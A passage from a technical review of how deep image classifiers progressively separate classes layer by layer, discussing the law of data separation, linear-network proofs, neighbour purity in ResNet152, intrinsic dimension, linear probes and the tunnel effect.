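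- **Networks with shortcuts.** In small residual networks it failed from layer to layer, but held when He and Su counted each block of two or three layers as one step. It was less clear in ResNet18, even by block.
- **No batch normalization.** Batch normalization rescales each unit's outputs over the current batch of images to a standard mean and spread. Without it, the networks were hard to train, and the law was often unclear even in those that trained well.
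- **Test images.** He and Su found only a "fuzzy version" of the law.

The residual networks raise a problem for the claim that every layer contributes equally. If the law fails for layers but holds for blocks, the researchers are choosing which unit to count after seeing the result. Blocks may be a reasonable choice, since a shortcut rejoins the main path only at the end of a block. But the finding doesn't show that the layers within a block contribute equally to merging.

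He and Su also compared ordinary training of a 20-layer network with training it in two stages, first the first ten layers with the last ten frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen. Both networks labelled every training image correctly. The ordinary network followed the law, with a correlation of −0.997, and labelled 23.85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The network trained in two stages had a correlation of −0.971, which He and Su count as a failure of the law, and labelled 19.67% correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The law can therefore hold almost perfectly on the training images of a network that has mostly memorised them.

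He and Su give one reason why equal factors might be useful. Suppose two layers must together reduce $D$ to 0.09 of its starting value. They could do so with factors of 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.9. If a disturbance to the weights adds 0.01 to each factor, the product rises by about 7% with equal factors and 11% with unequal ones. He and Su prove that equal factors are always the least sensitive to a small disturbance of this kind, though they concede that real disturbances are unlikely to be the same size in every layer. Even if equal factors are useful, that doesn't explain why training would produce them.

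### Proofs for networks without activation functions

Most of the theory concerns deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a single matrix could replace the whole network. Training still determines how much each layer contributes, so these networks are a simple setting for studying why the shares would be equal.

Suppose each class has $n$ training images, and all images are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The mean of $n$ such vectors has length $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the target output for each class is a vector of length 1, the network must stretch each class mean by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The layers could divide this stretching in many ways, but dividing it equally needs the smallest weights. For example, three layers can stretch a vector eightfold with factors of 2, 2 and 2, whose squares add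 up to 12, or with factors of 8, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 66. A network with the smallest weights that fit the labels therefore stretches the class means by $n^{1/(2L)}$ at each of its $L$ layers.

The differences between images of the same class behave in another way. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* proves that, from suitable starting weights, training changes how a layer stretches its input in only a few directions, at most twice as many as there are classes. In every other direction, the layer keeps multiplying by its starting scale, $\varepsilon$. Most differences between images of the same class lie in these unchanged directions, so if $\varepsilon$ is small they shrink at every layer. Relative spread uses squared distances, so its factor per layer is approximately

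$$\frac{R_{\ell+1}}{R_\ell} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}$$

With ten images per class, six layers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the factor is about 0.06. Same-class distances shrink by 70% at each layer in this model. This happens because the weights start small and stay small in the directions in which images of a class differ, not because the layers learn to bring the images together.

The theorem is weaker than this calculation. For $K$ classes, it bounds the factor by $2(\sqrt{K}+1)\varepsilon^2$, which guarantees a minimum fall at each layer but not an equal one. In the accompanying experiments, which used five classes of ten random vectors and 6, 8 or 10 layers, the factor was nearly constant with and without activation functions. But these experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, while for five classes the theorem requires a value below 0.39, and one of its other conditions lowers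 the limit much further. At 0.5 the bound is about 1.6, which doesn't guarantee any fall. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem, though they suggest that the pattern also holds outside its conditions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, allow inputs that are only nearly at right angles to each other. They assume that the trained weights are the smallest that solve the task, and that neighbouring layers stretch by nearly the same amounts in matching directions (a property called balance). They also assume that each weight matrix is approximately low-rank, with a few large stretches and shrinkage in all other directions. Under these assumptions, the relative spread falls geometrically from layer to layer, with a factor of order $\varepsilon^2/n^{1/L}$. In a six-layer linear network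 they trained, the measured values were close to the theoretical bounds.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the separation between classes, defined as 1 minus the largest cosine between any two class means, grows linearly with depth. Each layer adds an amount of order $(\theta + 4\delta)/L$, where $\theta$ measures how far the inputs are from being at right angles to each other and $\delta$ measures how far the weights are from balance. Over all $L$ layers the total is of order $\theta + 4\delta$, which is small when the assumptions hold well. If the inputs are almost at right angles, so are the class means, and they have little room to turn further apart. In this theory, classes therefore become easier to tell apart mainly through compression within each class, which may not be true of real images.

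*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* does without assumptions about the trained weights. It starts from random weights with a known distribution and derives the most probable inner products between the training images at each layer, given their labels. The main assumption is that the inputs are exchangeable, so that the inner product of two different images depends only on whether they share a class. The relative spread then follows an exact law:

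$$R_\ell = R_0\left(\frac{t_W}{t_B}\right)^{\ell}, \qquad t_W \approx 1-\frac{C}{N}, \qquad t_B \approx 1+\frac{r-C}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $N$ is the number of units per layer, and $r$ is a rate that depends on the data and the network. The approximations hold when the network fits its labels closely. Each layer multiplies the variance within classes by $t_W$ and the variance between class means by $t_B$, up to a shared scale factor.

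Suppose there are five classes, 256 units per layer, a rate of 20 and a common scale factor of 1. Each layer then reduces the variance within classes by 2% and increases the variance between class means by almost 6%. After 16 layers, the relative spread has fallen by 71%, but images are only 15% closer to their class mean. The rest of the fall comes from class means moving apart. The same equal-factor law can therefore result from images coming together, as in the model with small starting weights, or mostly from classes separating, as here.

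In wide networks, the total fall is approximately $e^{-rL/N}$, where $L$ is the depth, $N$ is the width, and $r$ depends only on $L/N$. Doubling both depth and width therefore has almost no effect, while doubling the width alone makes the classes merge less. The prediction matched networks with 16 layers of 256 units trained on four artificial classes, except that the fall was slower in the first layers. These networks were trained by gradient descent with added random noise, which fits the theory's assumptions better than ordinary training does.

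### Whether real classifiers meet the assumptions

| Assumption | Where it is used | Ordinary image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No activation functions | All three proofs | Not met |
| Inputs at right angles, or nearly so | *The Law of Parsimony*; Wang and colleagues | Not met by pixels |
| Exchangeable inputs | *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law* | Met roughly at best |
| Equally large classes | All three proofs | Met by many benchmarks, less often elsewhere |
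| Perfect fit to the training labels | *The Law of Parsimony* | Nearly met late in training |
| Balanced weights | *The Law of Parsimony*; Wang and colleagues | Uncertain with activation functions and batch normalization |
| Small stretches in most directions | *The Law of Parsimony*; Wang and colleagues | Depends on starting weights and training |

CIFAR-10 images do not satisfy the assumption of right angles. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 images can be at right angles to one another, but the training set has 50,000. Pixel values are also never negative, so two photographs almost always form an angle well below 90 degrees unless someone subtracts an average first. Exchangeability allows more images than dimensions only in special arrangements. It also requires every pair of classes to be equally similar, but pictures of cats presumably resemble pictures of dogs more than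 they resemble pictures of trucks.

Wang and colleagues defend the use of linear networks with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They compared a network of eight layers with activation functions to one with three such layers followed by five linear ones. In both, linear probes labeled almost all training images correctly after the first few layers, and the activations then varied in fewer and fewer directions. This makes the linear theory a plausible guide to the deep layers, where a linear probe can already tell the classes apart, but a poor one to the shallow layers, where images of different classes are still mixed together.

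All three proofs are also about the relative spread, whereas He and Su's law is about the collapse ratio. When images are at right angles to one another, the differences within a class are at right angles to the differences between class means, so the collapse ratio is already 0 at the input and cannot fall. The same is true of exchangeable inputs. He and Su note that linear transformations leave the collapse ratio roughly unchanged, and conclude that activation functions are essential to the law. The linear proofs therefore explain why a related quantity changes by an equal factor at each layer, but they do not prove the law that He and Su observed.

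### Nonlinearity and noise

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, observe that "just as many networks do not abide by" the law. They trained fully connected networks with seven hidden layers of 100 units, mostly on 2,560 MNIST images, and measured the logarithm of the relative spread at each layer. If every layer changes the spread by the same factor, these values form a straight line when plotted against depth.

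They varied the nonlinearity with an activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is linear, and at $\alpha = 0$ all negative sums become zero. They varied the noise in training by corrupting the labels and images, changing the learning rate, changing the batch size, and using dropout, which sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step.

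All four kinds of noise had the same effect. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, most of the separation happened in the deep layers. More noise made the layers' shares equal, and still more shifted most of the separation to the shallow layers. The curves for test images were similar in shape to those for training images, which is stronger evidence about new images than most studies of spread provide. With larger training sets, however, the curves were more likely to be wavy, and neither deep nor shallow layers consistently contributed more.

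Shi and colleagues explain these results by comparing the network to a row of blocks joined by springs. One end of the row is fixed, and a steady force pulls the other end towards a target. Each spring's extension represents how much one layer reduces the logarithm of the relative spread, and friction under the blocks represents nonlinearity. Without friction, all springs extend equally. With friction, each block absorbs some of the pull, so the springs furthest from the pulling end extend least. In the same way, nonlinearity weakens or distorts the training signal as it passes back from the output to the shallow layers.

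Without noise, each spring is longer than the one before it by

$$d_{\ell+1}-d_\ell = \frac{\mu_{\rightarrow}}{k}$$

where $\mu_{\rightarrow}$ is the friction against movement towards the target and $k$ is the stiffness of the springs. Suppose that there are eight springs with a stiffness of 1 and a total extension of 1. Without friction, each extends by 0.125. With a friction of 0.02, the extensions rise from 0.055 for the first spring to 0.195 for the last.

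Noise shakes the blocks in both directions, so friction against backward movement, $\mu_{\leftarrow}$, begins to matter. When the noise is strong, the difference becomes approximately

$$d_{\ell+1}-d_\ell \approx \frac{\mu_{\rightarrow}-\mu_{\leftarrow}}{2k}$$

If the backward friction is 0.06, the difference is −0.02, and the first spring extends by 0.195 and the last by 0.055. The extensions are equal at some intermediate level of noise. Shi and colleagues justify the larger backward friction by pointing out that noise builds up as activations pass through a network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest training signal.

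The friction model reproduces the pattern well, but it is an analogy, not a derivation. Shi and colleagues chose the friction values to produce curves like those of the networks, and they give no independent way to measure a network's friction. The training experiments are stronger evidence than the model. They also show that the proofs for linear networks depend on training with little noise. When noise was added to a deep linear network trained on orthogonal data, the shallow layers contributed more than an equal share.

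Shi and colleagues suggest that equal shares should go with better accuracy on new images, just as equally stretched springs store the least energy. This prediction can be tested. In a convolutional network for MNIST whose deep layers contributed most, adding 5% dropout made the shares nearly equal and improved test accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% shifted the larger share to the shallow layers and lowered accuracy. The most equal shares coincided with the best accuracy in most of their other experiments too, but when they varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the deep layers of the best networks contributed slightly more. The differences in accuracy can also be small. In one comparison on MNIST, with a single run of each network, accuracy was 92.52% for a network with nearly equal shares and 91.93% for one that relied more on its deep layers.

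Some layers contribute nothing. In a 20-layer network, Shi and colleagues found that the relative spread stopped falling, and even rose, between layers 14 and 18. When they removed every layer after the 13th and trained a new output layer, the shortened network labelled 89.6% of test images correctly. Retraining all of its layers raised this only to 90.1%.

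## When images of one class become each other's nearest neighbours

Neighbour purity directly measures the layer at which an image's nearest neighbours begin to share its class, which a falling relative spread doesn't show. In convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, purity stays low through most layers and then rises steeply near the output.

The main evidence comes from *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, by Diego Doimo and colleagues. They took 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, and passed them through publicly available ResNets and VGGs that were already trained. At selected layers, they found the 30 images closest to each image in plain distance. Purity at layer $\ell$ is then

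$$\chi^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i^{\ell}}{30}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $n_i^{\ell}$ is how many of image $i$'s 30 neighbours share its class. A random arrangement would give a purity of about 0.003, because only 299 of the other 89,999 images belong to the same class as any given image.

Doimo and colleagues also measured the overlap between two layers, which is the fraction of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that are the same in both. Overlap doesn't depend on labels, so it can show images changing neighbours even when purity stays the same.

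### The late rise in purity

In ResNet152, which has 152 layers, purity was only 0.10 at layer 142. It then rose to 0.72 near the output, so most of the change happened in the last 7% of the layers.

The earlier layers also changed which images were neighbours. The first layer replaced about 80% of each image's neighbours. From there to layer 142, consecutive layers shared about 95% of neighbours, but between layers 10 and 142, half of an image's neighbours still changed every 20 to 30 layers. At that rate, an image would lose almost all of its layer 10 neighbours by layer 142, and most of the new ones would also be from the wrong class. At layer 142, the overlap between consecutive layers dropped to 55%.

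Part of that drop may come from the network's design. Layer 142 is the last layer of a block, and the next block halves the height and width of the feature maps. Neighbours also changed more than usual at the earlier block boundaries. But *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in 2022, reports that purity kept rising inside the last block, from about 0.2 at layer 145 to about 0.5 at layer 148 and 0.7 at layer 151. The average pooling comes after layer 151, so it can't explain these increases.

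Images varied widely around these averages. At layer 151, some images had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others had almost none from theirs. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which crystals form at some points in a liquid while the rest is still fluid.

The late rise doesn't depend much on the number of images or neighbours. It was hard to see only with 300 neighbours, as expected, since each image has just 299 others in its class. Doimo found the rise in ten convolutional networks from four families, and it tended to be later and steeper in the deeper ones. But all these results are for training images. Purity would probably be lower for new images, since a ResNet152 that Doimo trained labelled only about 78% of test images correctly.

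### Large groups that split

High purity doesn't mean that a class forms a single group. On the interleaved line in the table of arrangements above, purity is 1 but each class consists of two separate pairs. To find the groups themselves, Doimo and colleagues looked for density peaks, places where images are more crowded than in their surroundings. They estimated the density around image $i$ as

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\,r_i^{\,d}}$$

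Here $r_i$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d$ is the number of dimensions that the images effectively occupy, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The formula divides the fraction of images inside a ball by the ball's volume.

An image is a peak if it has a higher density than all its neighbours and isn't a neighbour of any denser image. Every other image joins the same group as its nearest denser neighbour. Some peaks are accidents of sampling, so the method also finds the densest point on the border between two groups. If a peak is not clearly denser than that point, the method merges the two groups.

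This method doesn't use labels. In ResNet152 it gave the following sequence, shown here with the purity at each layer:

| Layer | Neighbour purity | Density peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Near 0 | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | Near 0 | One peak |
| 97 | Near 0 | Two large peaks, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 142 | 0.10 | The same two peaks, with 97% of images |
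| 145 | 0.2 | Smaller peaks appear, such as spiders, cars and some dog breeds |
| 148 | 0.5 | Many more, for single classes or groups such as birds and ships |
| 151 | 0.7 | Many peaks match single classes |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | Roughly one peak per class |

In ResNet152, classes form by separating from larger groups of similar images. The number of peaks rises after layer 34, and purity stays low until the two large groups break up. If classes instead formed by small groups joining, as the common picture suggests, a few dozen cats in one place would merge with a few dozen in another, and the number of peaks would fall with depth. Purity would also be high early on, because a cat in a tight group of 50 cats has only cats as neighbours. The only large groups that join are the light and dark images, before layer 34, and this removes a distinction that has little to do with class.

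This method could miss groups of four or five images. Such groups would raise the purity measured with fewer neighbours, but the curve had much the same shape over a wide range of neighbour counts.

The "animal" and "artifact" peaks only partly match the true categories. Doimo and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings of the images agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. It reached only 0.22. If the two peaks and the two categories were all the same size, this would mean that about 73% of images were in the right peak.

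The number of peaks also depends on how many neighbours go into the density estimate. The original method used 30 neighbours for every image and found 229 peaks at the output for 300 classes, so some classes must have shared a peak. Doimo later adapted the number of neighbours to each image and found 354 peaks at the output and 49 at the input, though most of the input peaks contained only a few images. The output may have more peaks than classes because some classes contain subclasses.

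An image's nearest neighbours become mostly images of its own class before the classes separate into distinct groups. At layers 145, 148 and 151 of ResNet152, purity was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but the Rand index for the 300 classes was only 0.02, 0.12 and 0.4. In VGG19, purity at the output was 0.80, yet most of the 57,000 images outside the medium-sized groups were in large groups containing several classes.

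The order was similar during training. After one epoch, about 90% of an image's neighbours at the output of ResNet152 were in the same broad category as the image (animal or artifact). Purity for the 300 classes rose mostly in the first 13 epochs, while the Rand index rose steadily over all 90.

### Intrinsic dimension and hub images

The single peak at layer 34 coincides with the highest measured intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing much information. Points along a coiled wire, for example, have three coordinates in space but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each point.

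Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from each image's two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $\mu$ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, then

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions the median ratio is 1.41, but in 100 dimensions it is 1.007. The estimate is higher when the two distances are more nearly equal. Estimates above about 20 tend to be too low, and Ansuini and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

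They applied this to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven classes and estimating the dimension of each class separately. In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the network's depth, then fell towards the output. In an untrained VGG-16, it stayed nearly constant across the layers. In the trained networks, the estimate for images from all classes together ranged from about 12 in ResNet152 to 25 in AlexNet at the last hidden layer. Since the rise occurred within single classes, the early layers seem to make images of one class differ in more ways, at least by this measure.

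*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found the same rise and fall in four networks with three estimators. This is only weak confirmation, because all three estimators are based on ratios of neighbour distances.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that in nearly all standard networks, the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The layers of these networks can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they cannot turn a two-dimensional sheet into a three-dimensional solid. They conclude that estimates of intrinsic dimension don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, because a measure of that spread rose and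 fell very similarly.

The proof rules out a true rise in dimension in the early layers, but not a true fall in the later ones. It also concerns infinitely small distances, whereas an estimator uses the distances between sampled images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that a surface stretched enough in one direction appears to have only one dimension. For example, a few hundred points on a ribbon 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide look like points on a line. If a layer shortens the ribbon to 1 unit, the same points look two-dimensional, although the ribbon always had two dimensions. Brightness may be one such long direction in ImageNet, since the light and dark peaks have disappeared by layer 34. On artificial data, the same paper found that the estimated dimension only fell with depth.

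Layer 34 also has hubs, images that appear in the neighbour lists of very many others. An image appears in 30 neighbour lists on average, but one image at layer 34 appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000. Doimo and colleagues found that the images at this layer form something like a high-dimensional sphere, with a few images near the centre. Two random points on such a sphere of radius $r$ are about $1.41r$ apart, but each is only $r$ from the centre. An image near the centre is therefore closer to most images than they are to each other.

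The hubs were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. They may cause some of the low purity in the middle layers, because a picture of a dog can have a hub as its neighbour even if it is also fairly close to other dogs.

A lower intrinsic dimension near the output doesn't mean images of a class have merged. If a layer halves every distance, the ratios between distances stay the same, and so does the estimated dimension. Doimo found that single ImageNet classes still had an average dimension of about 19 at the output of ResNet152. Images of a class may be close together there, but they still differ in many ways.

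### Other networks and simpler datasets

Purity rose more gradually in a 24-block Vision Transformer that Doimo tested. This type of network divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Purity was about 0.4 by block 12, levelled off at around 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. Peaks for some single classes had already appeared in the middle of the network.

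However, this comparison isn't quite fair. For the Vision Transformer, Doimo used only the vector of 1,024 numbers from which the network predicts the class, but for ResNet152 he used whole feature maps, which contain 200,704 numbers at layer 142. Feature maps also record where features appear in the image, which can keep similar pictures apart, as the effect of pooling in Ben-Shaul and Dekel's networks suggests. Averaging each feature map over its positions before finding neighbours would show how much of the difference comes from this choice.

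*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* offers a newer comparison that uses held-out images. It measures how well the neighbours at layer $A$ predict those at layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1\big\rangle$$

One measure takes each image's nearest neighbour at layer $A$ and finds its rank among the image's neighbours at layer $B$. The average rank, multiplied by $2/N$, is near 0 if the neighbours stay the same and near 1 if they change at random. With 10,000 images, this value changed smoothly from layer to layer in a Vision Transformer. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it went back and forth irregularly, unlike the single late change in ResNet152. These results agree with Doimo's finding that neighbours change more gradually in the Vision Transformer, but they don't show when neighbours start to share a class.

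The same work shows the nearest neighbours of a few images. For a picture of a dog, the neighbours in the early layers mostly shared its green background. In the middle layers they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position in the picture, and in the last layers of the two classifiers they were dogs, often of the same breed. This order, from broad groups to narrow ones, matches that of the peaks in ResNet152, but a few examples can't establish how general it is.

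Even in ResNet152, purity rose more gradually on simpler datasets than on ImageNet. When Doimo and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10, the rise began around layer 34. On MNIST, purity was already 0.78 in the raw pixels, because images of the same digit overlap closely. When the researchers shrank the digits and moved them to random positions, it started at only about 0.17. In both versions of MNIST, the measured intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant while purity rose.

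### How a smooth law can produce a sudden jump

A steady fall in spread can produce a sudden rise in purity, so the late jump doesn't necessarily contradict He and Su's law of data separation, in which every layer reduces the spread by about the same factor. The following hypothetical example illustrates this.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates and images vary around their class mean with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The squared distance between two images of the same class then averages 2,000. If the squared distance between any two class means is $G$, the squared distance between two images of different classes averages $2{,}000 + G$.

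A particular image is not exactly 2,000 away from every other image in its class. If its own squared distance from the class mean is 1,000, its squared distances to the others have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\times 1{,}000 + 4\times 1{,}000} \approx 77$$

An image's nearest neighbours come from all classes when $G$ is much smaller than 77, because random variation hides the gap between classes. Almost all of them share the image's class once $G$ is several times larger than 77.

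Now suppose that each layer doubles $G$ and leaves the variation within classes unchanged. The relative spread halves at every layer, exactly as a law of equal factors requires. This table gives the approximate purity for 30 neighbours and 300 images per class:

| Squared gap $G$ | Relative spread, 300 classes | Purity, 300 classes | Purity, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
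| 32 | 63 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 31 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 128 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 512 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With 300 classes, most of the change happens while the gap grows from 128 to 512, and nearly all of that happens in one layer. At least 20 of an average image's 30 neighbours change in that layer, so the overlap between consecutive layers also drops sharply. The relative spread halves in that layer, as it does everywhere else.

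With ten classes, the rise begins earlier and takes more layers. Fewer images from other classes could fill the 30 nearest-neighbour places, so even a small gap raises purity. This may partly explain why purity rises more gradually on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

In this example, the average distance between images of the same class stays at about 44.7, the square root of 2,000. When purity reaches 0.95, images of different classes are about 47.5 apart, only 6% farther. Purity can therefore rise suddenly without any merging as measured by plain distance.

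The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that relative spread falls steadily in ResNet152. He and Su's clearest results come from much smaller networks, and the plateau that Parker and colleagues found is evidence against a steady fall in general. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes squared distances fluctuate more and would delay the jump. Measuring relative spread and purity at the same layers of ResNet152 would show whether its late jump comes from a steady or an abrupt fall in spread.

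## What linear probes and similarity between layers show

The class of an image can be easy to read from a layer where most of the image's neighbours still belong to other classes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how readable the classes are by training a linear probe on each layer of a network. For an activation vector $h$, the probe calculates

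$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, so $Wh+b$ gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers train $W$ and $b$ on the true labels. Every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum, so a poor result doesn't come from an unlucky starting point.

### Probe accuracy at each layer

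Alain and Bengio put probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network has four stages, each with twice as many feature maps as the one before, and each stage consists of several small groups of layers with a shortcut around them. These are the percentages of held-out images that the probes labelled incorrectly:

| Stage | Feature maps | Error after the first group | Error after the last group |
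|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94 | 88 |
| 2 | 512 | 87 | 76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77 | 51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41 | 31 |

The probes' error fell at almost every step, which Alain and Bengio found surprising because standard training only scores the final output. Part of the fall may come from their method of averaging each feature map to a single number, which gave the last probe eight times as many inputs as the first. But 53 percentage points of the 63-point fall occurred within stages, where the number of feature maps stays the same.

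The end of stage 3 corresponds to layer 142 of ResNet152, where Doimo and colleagues found a neighbour purity of only 0.10. In ResNet-50, a probe at the end of stage 3 labelled 49% of images correctly, choosing among 1,000 classes. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and the neighbour counts used whole feature maps, but the gap is large, and the plane example shows how such a gap can arise.

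When probe accuracy rises in deeper layers, information about the class has become easier for a linear classifier to use. The amount of information hasn't increased. Each layer calculates its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can lose information about the image but can't add any.

This improvement does not require training. In a small convolutional network for MNIST with random weights, probe error on test images fell from 8% at the pixels to 2% in the later layers, with most of the drop at the first activation function. These layers had not learned to bring images of the same digit together, and Schilling and colleagues found that random transformations slightly worsened class separation on average.

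Extra coordinates also make a linear classifier's task easier. If a layer has at least $n-1$ coordinates, a hyperplane can generally split $n$ images into any two groups, even if their labels are random. A probe's accuracy in a wide layer is therefore informative only when measured on images the probe wasn't trained on.

### Exact separation on training images

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, use a stricter measure than probe accuracy. They look for a flat cut with every image of a class on one side, and count how many images of other classes are on that side too:

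$$s(A,B) = 1-\frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H\supseteq A}|B\cap H|$$

Here $A$ is the set of images in the class, $B$ is the set of all other images, and $H$ is everything on one side of the cut. A value of 1 means the cut separates the class perfectly. On the interleaved line in the table of arrangements above, the best cut for class A leaves two images of class B on the wrong side, so the value is $1-2/4=0.5$.

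Wei and colleagues prove that multiplying activations by a weight matrix and adding constants leaves this measure unchanged, as long as no dimensions are lost. Such a step could shrink the plane example a hundredfold in the horizontal direction, so that the images of each class almost coincide, but the measure would be 1 both before and after. Classes can therefore be perfectly separated with any amount of spread within each class.

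They applied the measure to the training images of a 12-block Vision Transformer for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Their search may miss the best cut, so its results are lower bounds, but a value of 1 proves that a class is separable. After the first block's activation function, 177 classes were provably separable in the trained network, compared with about 65 before training. The trained network's count stayed at 177 in every later block.

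By this measure, the last 11 blocks brought no improvement. The constant count suggests that something other than depth limits the remaining 23 classes. Identical pictures with different labels, for example, would make perfect separation impossible at any layer. In the larger Vision Transformer that Doimo tested, however, purity was still rising in the second half of the network.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, found a more gradual increase with another measure, mostly using pictures of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They took the difference between the activation vectors of every aeroplane and every car, and measured how consistently these differences pointed from one class mean to the other. Layers closer to the output generally had higher values. But training a deep network doesn't always make classes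 easier to separate. When they first trained a network without labels, the values fell below those of the raw pixels, and rose only once training with labels began.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tunnel Effect* that large image classifiers divide into two parts. The earlier layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the activations and add little to accuracy.

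They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. They then trained a probe at every layer. This table gives the layer at which probe accuracy reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Dataset | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 12 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
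| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

Masarczyk and colleagues place the transition in VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 around layer 8. In ResNet-34 on the same dataset, its position varies by nine layers depending on the threshold, so the division isn't sharp in every network.

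The numerical rank of a layer measures how compressed its activations are. It is the number of directions in which their variance is more than a thousandth of the maximum. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. In ResNet-34, it stayed higher and spiked at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last stage. Removing the shortcuts eliminated the spike.

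If every image sat exactly on its class mean, ten classes would vary in at most nine directions, so nearly complete merging would produce a rank of about ten. But such a rank doesn't prove merging, because images of a class could still be spread out along the remaining directions. The threshold also hides small variances that can add up. For example, 1,000 directions with 0.0009 of the largest variance each would together have 90% as much variance as the largest.

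Masarczyk and colleagues have more direct evidence from VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. In the tunnel, the deeper half of this network, the average squared distance between images and their class mean fell, while the class means moved further apart. Most studies of spread use relative measures, but this one uses plain distance. A general shrinking of the activations can't explain the result, because it would also have brought the class means closer together.

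In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 regardless of depth, so adding layers only lengthened it. This agrees with Schilling and colleagues' finding that networks of different depths follow the same curve. Shorter VGGs trained from scratch also reached similar accuracy, unless they had fewer layers than the original network's extractor.

The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's, but resetting them to their starting values badly reduced accuracy. The deep layers may add little to what a probe can read, but they still have to pass that information on to the output.

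### What compression loses

Masarczyk and colleagues also tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 represent unfamiliar images. At each layer, they trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the numerical rank.

Merging is a plausible cause of the fall in accuracy. A layer that moves all pictures of trucks towards one point discards differences between trucks, and some of those differences might help to tell a bus from a tractor. STL-10 lost the least accuracy, which fits this explanation because nine of its ten classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Rank and accuracy fell over the same layers, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that one caused the other.

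Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that the loss is far from universal. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested each on eight unfamiliar datasets. Their main measure was the share of accuracy that a network retains:

$$r = 100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

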